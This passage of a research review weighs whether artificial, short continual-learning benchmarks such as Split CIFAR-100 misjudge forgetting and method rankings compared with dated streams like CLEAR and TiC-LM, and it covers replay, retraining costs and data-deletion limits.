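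| Model | Data up to | Launch | Age of data at launch | Earliest retirement | Age of data by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months | 9 June 2027 | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months | 1 September 2027 | 14 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 (Bedrock) | 4 months | 8 September 2027 (Bedrock) | 16 months |

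A realistic delay for these models is therefore anywhere from about 2 months to at least 16 months. CLEAR's test on the next bucket, 7 to 12 months ahead, falls within that range.

Counting releases would overstate how often Claude models receive newer training data, because some releases keep the previous model's cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists May 2026 for Opus 5, and its current overview lists June 2026 for Opus 5.5. Between successive Opus models, the cutoff moved forward by five months, then zero, then four, then one. Fable 5.2 has the same June cutoff as Fable 5.1.

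It is much less clear how developers add that data. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most common way to take in a lot of new data was to discard the old network and train another from scratch on everything. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained and then substantially post-trained, which fits either training from scratch or continuing from an older model. Two releases with the same cutoff may likewise come from the same pretrained model or from separate runs on the same text.

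The realistic horizon depends on how many times a developer updates the same model. A developer that retrains from scratch each time has a horizon of one, however many models it releases. A developer that trains the same model on new data every five months would make 24 updates in ten years, compared with 120 for monthly updates. An agent that learns from every task, like those in Continual Learning Bench, could pass 120 updates in a week.

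## Do artificial and short tests miss the change that matters?

Critics of the standard continual learning tests argue that the tests mislead because they are artificial and short. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, cite a 2023 survey by Verwimp and colleagues, which concluded that most benchmarks represent extreme problems and few represent typical ones. For this criticism to matter in practice, four claims have to hold:

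1. In use, the data that a model meets change gradually, over years.
2. Standard tests instead contain a few abrupt changes.
3. This difference alters how much forgetting researchers measure, or which method looks best.
4. What the tests miss matters to the people who use the models.

### Gradual and sudden change in use

Dated collections of photographs and web text mostly suggest that change is gradual. In the web archives that Thomas and colleagues studied, for example, a model's extra loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year.

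Other real data change abruptly. *Renate* (Wistuba, Ferianc and colleagues, 2023), which presents a software library from Amazon for updating models, gives the example of a model that recognises land use in satellite images. The model trains on images of North America and then has to handle other regions. Its data change on the day someone uses it in a new region, even though the land itself hasn't changed. A factory's sensor readings can shift just as suddenly when the factory starts making a different product.

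Some data also recur, as holiday shopping does every year, but standard tests usually show each class only once. *LTLZinc* (2025), a framework for building other kinds of test, includes experiments in which classes reappear several times. These experiments exposed weaknesses in traditional methods.

Whether change looks gradual also depends on how often a developer updates the model. Even if the world changes at the same pace, training on new text every month gives the model twelve small changes a year, while waiting eighteen months gives it one large change. Korte and colleagues therefore distinguish the stream of data from the "task cut", the points where someone divides the stream into training periods.

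For a developer deciding how much old data to keep, the direction of change may matter more than its speed. *To Retain or to Adapt?* measures how far the best parameters for each new period lie from a fixed starting point. If the world keeps returning to similar states, this distance stays bounded. If each change is in a random direction, the average squared distance grows in proportion to the number of periods, so after 100 periods it is about 100 times its value after one. If the world drifts steadily in one direction, the squared distance grows with the square of the number of periods, so after 100 periods it is about 10,000 times its value after one.

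In their simplified model, the lasting harm that old data do to performance on current data grows at the same rate. Small changes that never reverse can therefore make old data more harmful than large jumps between a few recurring states.

### What researchers test on

Several recent papers use tests in which the data changes abruptly. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses four sequences of image collections, including DomainNet, which moves between styles such as photographs and sketches. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) uses CIFAR-100 with classes added in groups, and the long sequence of ImageNet class pairs from Dohare and colleagues. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses ten-task splits of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, plus the eight language tasks in TRACE.

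Some papers also use dated tests, especially in fields where the data come with dates. *FreeMOCA* (2026) tests a method for recognising malicious software on 12 monthly tasks from one collection and 9 yearly tasks, from 2008 to 2016, from another. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) tests a method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other public data, then on machine data from the engineering company Bosch.

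These examples cannot show how rare dated tests are. That would require a count of the tests that papers use, which the review by Korte and colleagues does not include. The claim that standard tests are abrupt is therefore well supported for the best-known benchmarks but less certain for the whole field.

The old tests persist for good reasons. Korte and colleagues describe them as inexpensive to run, reproducible and comparable across papers. *Load Balancing Neurons* built on published code from Dohare and colleagues, and for CIFAR-100 it could also reuse the published settings. A new dated benchmark starts without these advantages.

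A test built from dated material can still have artificial features. CLEAR divides its photographs into buckets with known boundaries, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes. A deployed model isn't told where such boundaries are. Korte and colleagues found that tests with gradual drift, including CLEAR and Wild-Time, present their data in blocks, while tests with an online stream, such as Continual Learning Bench, contain sudden shifts. None of the benchmarks they reviewed varies only the kind of shift, or only the way data is presented, on the same data. So when a method does better on CLEAR than on Split CIFAR-100, gradual drift is only one possible reason.

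### How the test changes the measured forgetting

Even the way data is divided into training periods can change the result. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) took 40 weeks of traffic records from a Czech internet provider and trained a network to forecast activity at 100 addresses. They divided the same records into periods of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives roughly 31, 9 or 6 updates, and kept the model and training budget the same.

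In tests of plain further training, replay, EWC and LwF, forecasting error, forgetting and backward transfer all changed substantially with the length of the periods, so results from a single division into periods partly reflect the choice of division. Moving a boundary slightly also changed the pattern of differences between periods more when the periods were short. For instance, moving a boundary near a sudden event can put the event in a different period.

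Korte and colleagues found a related effect in a small, controlled experiment. A student network learned to copy a teacher network whose weights moved smoothly along a fixed path. The researchers divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, keeping the total amount of training the same. With more tasks, the student did worse on the parts of the path that least resembled its end and better on the parts that resembled it most. When they ran the path backwards, the pattern of forgetting reversed. The student used only plain training, so the experiment doesn't show which method copes best.

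Gradual drift may also produce less forgetting than separate tasks. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) compares systems that find defects in manufactured products. On two tests with separate tasks, PatchCore, a replay system, had forgetting scores of 0.023 and 0.038. Under simulated drift in colour and blur, its scores were −0.043 and −0.022, meaning that training on the shifted images improved its detection on earlier ones. The researchers report lower forgetting under drift for all methods, although one system, DINOSaur, had already scored zero on the separate tasks. The products differed between tests, which may explain some of the gap.

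A study of language models gives a cleaner comparison because only the order of the training text differed. According to Korte and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues matched the results of full retraining when they trained a model on new text with the subjects mixed together, but got poor results when they trained it on the same text one subject at a time.

Abrupt tests therefore probably overstate forgetting for many gradual streams, but not for all of them. Garg and colleagues' image–caption models forgot a great deal without replay, even though they trained on timestamped web pages.

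### Which method wins

Mirzadeh and Ghasemzadeh defended toy problems by arguing that methods rank similarly on toy and larger tests. Korte and colleagues add that much of the reliable knowledge about forgetting and transfer came from artificial tests. Replay is the best example in their favour. It did well on small image datasets and later beat EWC and LwF on eleven years of web text.

The right amount of replay doesn't carry over so easily from artificial tests to gradual streams. Ibrahim and colleagues needed more replay to protect a model moving from English to German text than one moving between two English collections. An artificial test with abrupt changes is closer to the first case. A developer who chose a replay share on such a test would probably replay too much on a gradual stream, and the model would learn too little from the new text, as with TiC-LM's 1/t rule.

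GDumb beat its rivals on split MNIST but came last by a wide margin on CLEAR. A reversal like this can have causes other than gradual change, because methods often rank differently from one artificial test to another. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* uses four test sequences, including DomainNet and CDDB-Hard. The method DUCT had the best accuracy on DomainNet but lost 39.0 points to forgetting on CDDB-Hard. The most accurate method on CDDB-Hard lost 17.9 points on DomainNet.

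Wistuba and colleagues reproduced a published result on CIFAR-10 in which dark experience replay, a refinement of replay, clearly beat plain replay. When they changed the order in which the classes arrived and kept every setting the same, the advantage disappeared. Choosing the settings again at each update reduced the problem.

*To Retain or to Adapt?* comes closest to directly comparing gradual and abrupt change. The researchers trained one model on all the data seen so far and another on the current task alone, resetting its parameters each time a new task began. Both took the same number of steps with the same batch size. The scores measure performance on the current task, averaged over all of training.

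| Test | Change between tasks | Current task only, from scratch (%) | All data so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Gradual, dated | 46.5 | 68.1 |
| Five unrelated image data sets | Abrupt | 47.0 | 43.0 |
| Ten robot-arm tasks | Abrupt | 51.4 | 27.4 |

The model that scores best on the gradual test is not the one that scores best on the two abrupt tests. These scores don't measure how well a model remembers old tasks. The model that resets its parameters would do very badly on the usual final average over all tasks, because it keeps nothing. So the table supports the narrower conclusion that old data help a model learn the next task when change is gradual and can get in the way when it is abrupt.

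The amount of training per task also affects who wins. Old data give a model a head start on each new task, but they may also leave it with a slightly worse final result on that task. The researchers derive the point at which the two effects cancel:

break-even number of steps = total error saved by the head start / lasting extra error per step

In a hypothetical example, keeping old data gives a model a head start that saves 300 units of error in total but adds a lasting error of 0.05 per step, so it beats a model without old data only when tasks are shorter than 6,000 steps. On CLEAR, the lasting error was close to zero, so keeping old data never became harmful, though its advantage shrank from 21.6 points at 3,000 steps per task to about 10 at 12,000.

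The number of tasks in the sequence also matters. In the researchers' simplified model, old data help in a narrower range of conditions as the number of tasks rises from 10 to 500. A ten-task sequence would therefore tend to make methods that keep all old data look better than they would on a longer sequence.

Short tests can also fail to distinguish methods. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compared 90 combinations of methods. In pilot runs with five tasks, the combinations scored too similarly to tell apart, so the comparison began at ten tasks. The study dropped the weaker half then, halved the rest after 20 tasks, and ran only ten combinations to the full 100. This cut the training needed by 72%, but it assumes that a combination that does poorly over ten tasks will also do poorly over 100. That may not hold, because slow erasure and loss of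 plasticity can both take a long time to appear.

On real data streams, the best choice may be to update a model little or not at all. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) covers weather and air-pollution forecasts without marked task boundaries. For some wind-speed forecasts, a model that was never updated was competitive, and plain further training made those forecasts worse while improving temperature forecasts. The researchers suggest that LwF may preserve outdated predictions because it relies on a frozen copy of the model from earlier in the stream. They also found that an ordinary replay store gradually lost its oldest examples as new ones arrived, which weakened its protection against forgetting. A test with only a few tasks would hardly fill the store, so it could miss this effect.

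For malware, FreeMOCA beat training with no protection against forgetting by only 1.5 points on the monthly tasks and 1.0 on the yearly ones. When protection helps this little, a test split by date may rank methods mostly by chance.

### The missing comparison of rankings

None of these studies settles whether methods rank similarly on artificial and dated tests. *To Retain or to Adapt?* compares only two extreme strategies, and Filat and colleagues compare only four methods on a single stream. A better experiment would run ten or more methods on both kinds of test and correlate the two rankings.

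The two tests should use the same data. A researcher could take ten years of web text and present it once in date order and once sorted by subject, keeping the model, the number of updates and the total training the same. The researcher would then test both sets of models on the same held-out pages and measure the gap to a model trained on everything at once. Korte and colleagues warn that changing the order of tasks also changes how similar neighbouring tasks are, so the experiment would show whether the arrangement matters as a whole but could not separate those two effects.

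A standard measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the artificial test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the dated one. The squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 0.8. If instead the best method falls to last place, as GDumb did, and the other four keep their order, the ranks on the dated test become 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. The squared differences add up to 20, and the correlation is 0. In a small comparison, a large change in one method's rank can reduce the correlation to zero, and even with ten methods a value below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

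Two further checks would make the correlation easier to interpret. The first is to repeat the artificial test with several subject orders and see how well the resulting rankings agree, since a dated test can't be expected to agree with them better than they agree with one another. The second is to recalculate the correlation without the replay methods. If replay beats everything on both tests, it will raise the correlation, but its advantage is already known.

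Following Cha and Cho, the researcher would also choose each method's settings on one stretch of text and score the method on another.

Cost is probably one reason why this experiment is missing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so testing ten methods on two arrangements, with a billion-parameter model trained on 220 billion tokens each time, would take about 2.6 × 10²² operations. That is around 47,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s running at half their peak speed, or roughly $180,000 at the cloud price that Cho and colleagues quote, not counting tuning. Smaller models would be much cheaper to train, but the methods might rank differently at larger sizes.

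### Whether forgetting is the right target

Cho and colleagues argue that developers can avoid forgetting altogether by storing their data. If so, it matters little whether artificial tests misjudge forgetting. Storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month, they note, while a cloud machine with eight A100 chips costs over $30 an hour. At that storage price, and assuming about four bytes per token, the text for a 440-billion-token TiC-LM run would cost less than $45 a month to keep, which is less than the price of two hours on that machine. Most research on replay nevertheless allows only a tiny store, typically 20 images per class, or about 4% of the data in CIFAR-100.

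Cho and colleagues varied the size of the store on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. WA and FOSTER are specialised methods, and FOSTER doubles the size of the network. The last row is for a new network trained from scratch at every stage on the new and stored images.

| Method, average accuracy (%) | 4% of old images kept | 40% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
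| WA | 61.3 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| FOSTER | 66.2 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
| Cho and colleagues' method | 52.2 | 74.5 | 77.7 |
| Retraining from scratch | 46.2 | 70.0 | 78.9 |

With 4% of the old images stored, WA beats plain replay by almost 13 points, but with 80% stored it is 2 points behind. FOSTER stays slightly ahead of replay but takes four to five times as long to train. The best method therefore depends on the size of the store, which tests usually keep small even though many developers do not face that restriction.

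As the store grew, the networks forgot less but also learned new classes less well. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking share of new data in each batch. To counter it, their method moves the less important parameters partway back to their previous values early in each task, then averages the weights over the rest of training.

All of this evidence comes from artificial sequences, the kind of test under dispute. Results from the dated benchmarks partly support it, since replay protected old knowledge in both TiC-CLIP and TiC-LM. But stored data can't supply facts from after the last update, which a search tool often can.

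In 2023, Wistuba and colleagues saw little sign that practical systems used state-of-the-art continual learning algorithms. They described published work as mostly academic, with artificial tests and unrealistically small replay stores.

That could mean that companies did not need the methods, or that the methods came in an unusable form. Existing software ran a whole sequence of tasks in one session, but a company may update its model days or weeks apart and must save everything between updates. The remark is three years old and doesn't cover what AI laboratories do in private, so it is weak evidence about demand today.

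### Cost, deleted data and frequent updates

Retraining from scratch works well where developers have the time and computing power. Chavan (2023), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Industrial Continual Learning Scenarios*, compared it with four continual learning methods on a subset of ImageNet. Retraining on all the data reached 83.7% accuracy but took 261 hours and 33 kilowatt-hours. The continual methods took 55 to 180 hours and 6 to 21 kilowatt-hours, but reached only 69% to 72%.

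After T updates with the same amount of new data each, retraining on everything every time has taken (T + 1)/2 times as much computation as training once on each new batch. That factor is 6.5 for a year of monthly updates and about 60 for ten years. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report on a research seminar, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues call it unsustainable to retrain from scratch whenever new data arrive. The extra computation is much easier to manage for a developer who replaces a model every year or two.

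Janetzky and colleagues write that manufacturers often cannot store historical data because of its volume, governance rules or the limits of their systems. Their method, ReCL, reconstructs old examples from the trained network. Training tends to push a network towards parameters that separate the classes by the widest possible margin, and those parameters hold enough information to recover approximate training examples. ReCL then mixes these with the new data, much like replay. The researchers report large gains on the public tests and on Bosch's machine data.

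If a rule requires a company to erase customers' records, keeping a network from which someone can reconstruct them may not satisfy that rule.

A ban on storing past data rules out replay, the most reliable protection against forgetting. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) tests a compact language model that translates operators' requests into settings for a computing platform. When trained in successive stages without protection, the model forgot on both streams of requests, about three times as much on one as on the other. It left out required clauses and invented names of settings. Replay almost eliminated the forgetting, but the researchers note that some platforms may not retain past data, and they leave training without replay to future work.

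Frequent updates also leave too little time for full retraining. This applies to models that learn every night, like the ones Kongsilp tested, and even more to agents that learn after every task. A search tool or a written memory avoids the training, but a system that uses one can still forget, as the agent that used GEPA did.

How much the missed forgetting matters depends on the developer. A laboratory that keeps all its text and retrains every year is little affected if a benchmark misjudges how much a model forgets between updates. A manufacturer that must delete its data, or a service that learns daily, needs to know how a method performs over hundreds of small updates with no stored data. Split CIFAR-100 is too short to measure this. TiC-LM's run without replay comes closer, though repeated web pages probably gave the model some replay anyway.
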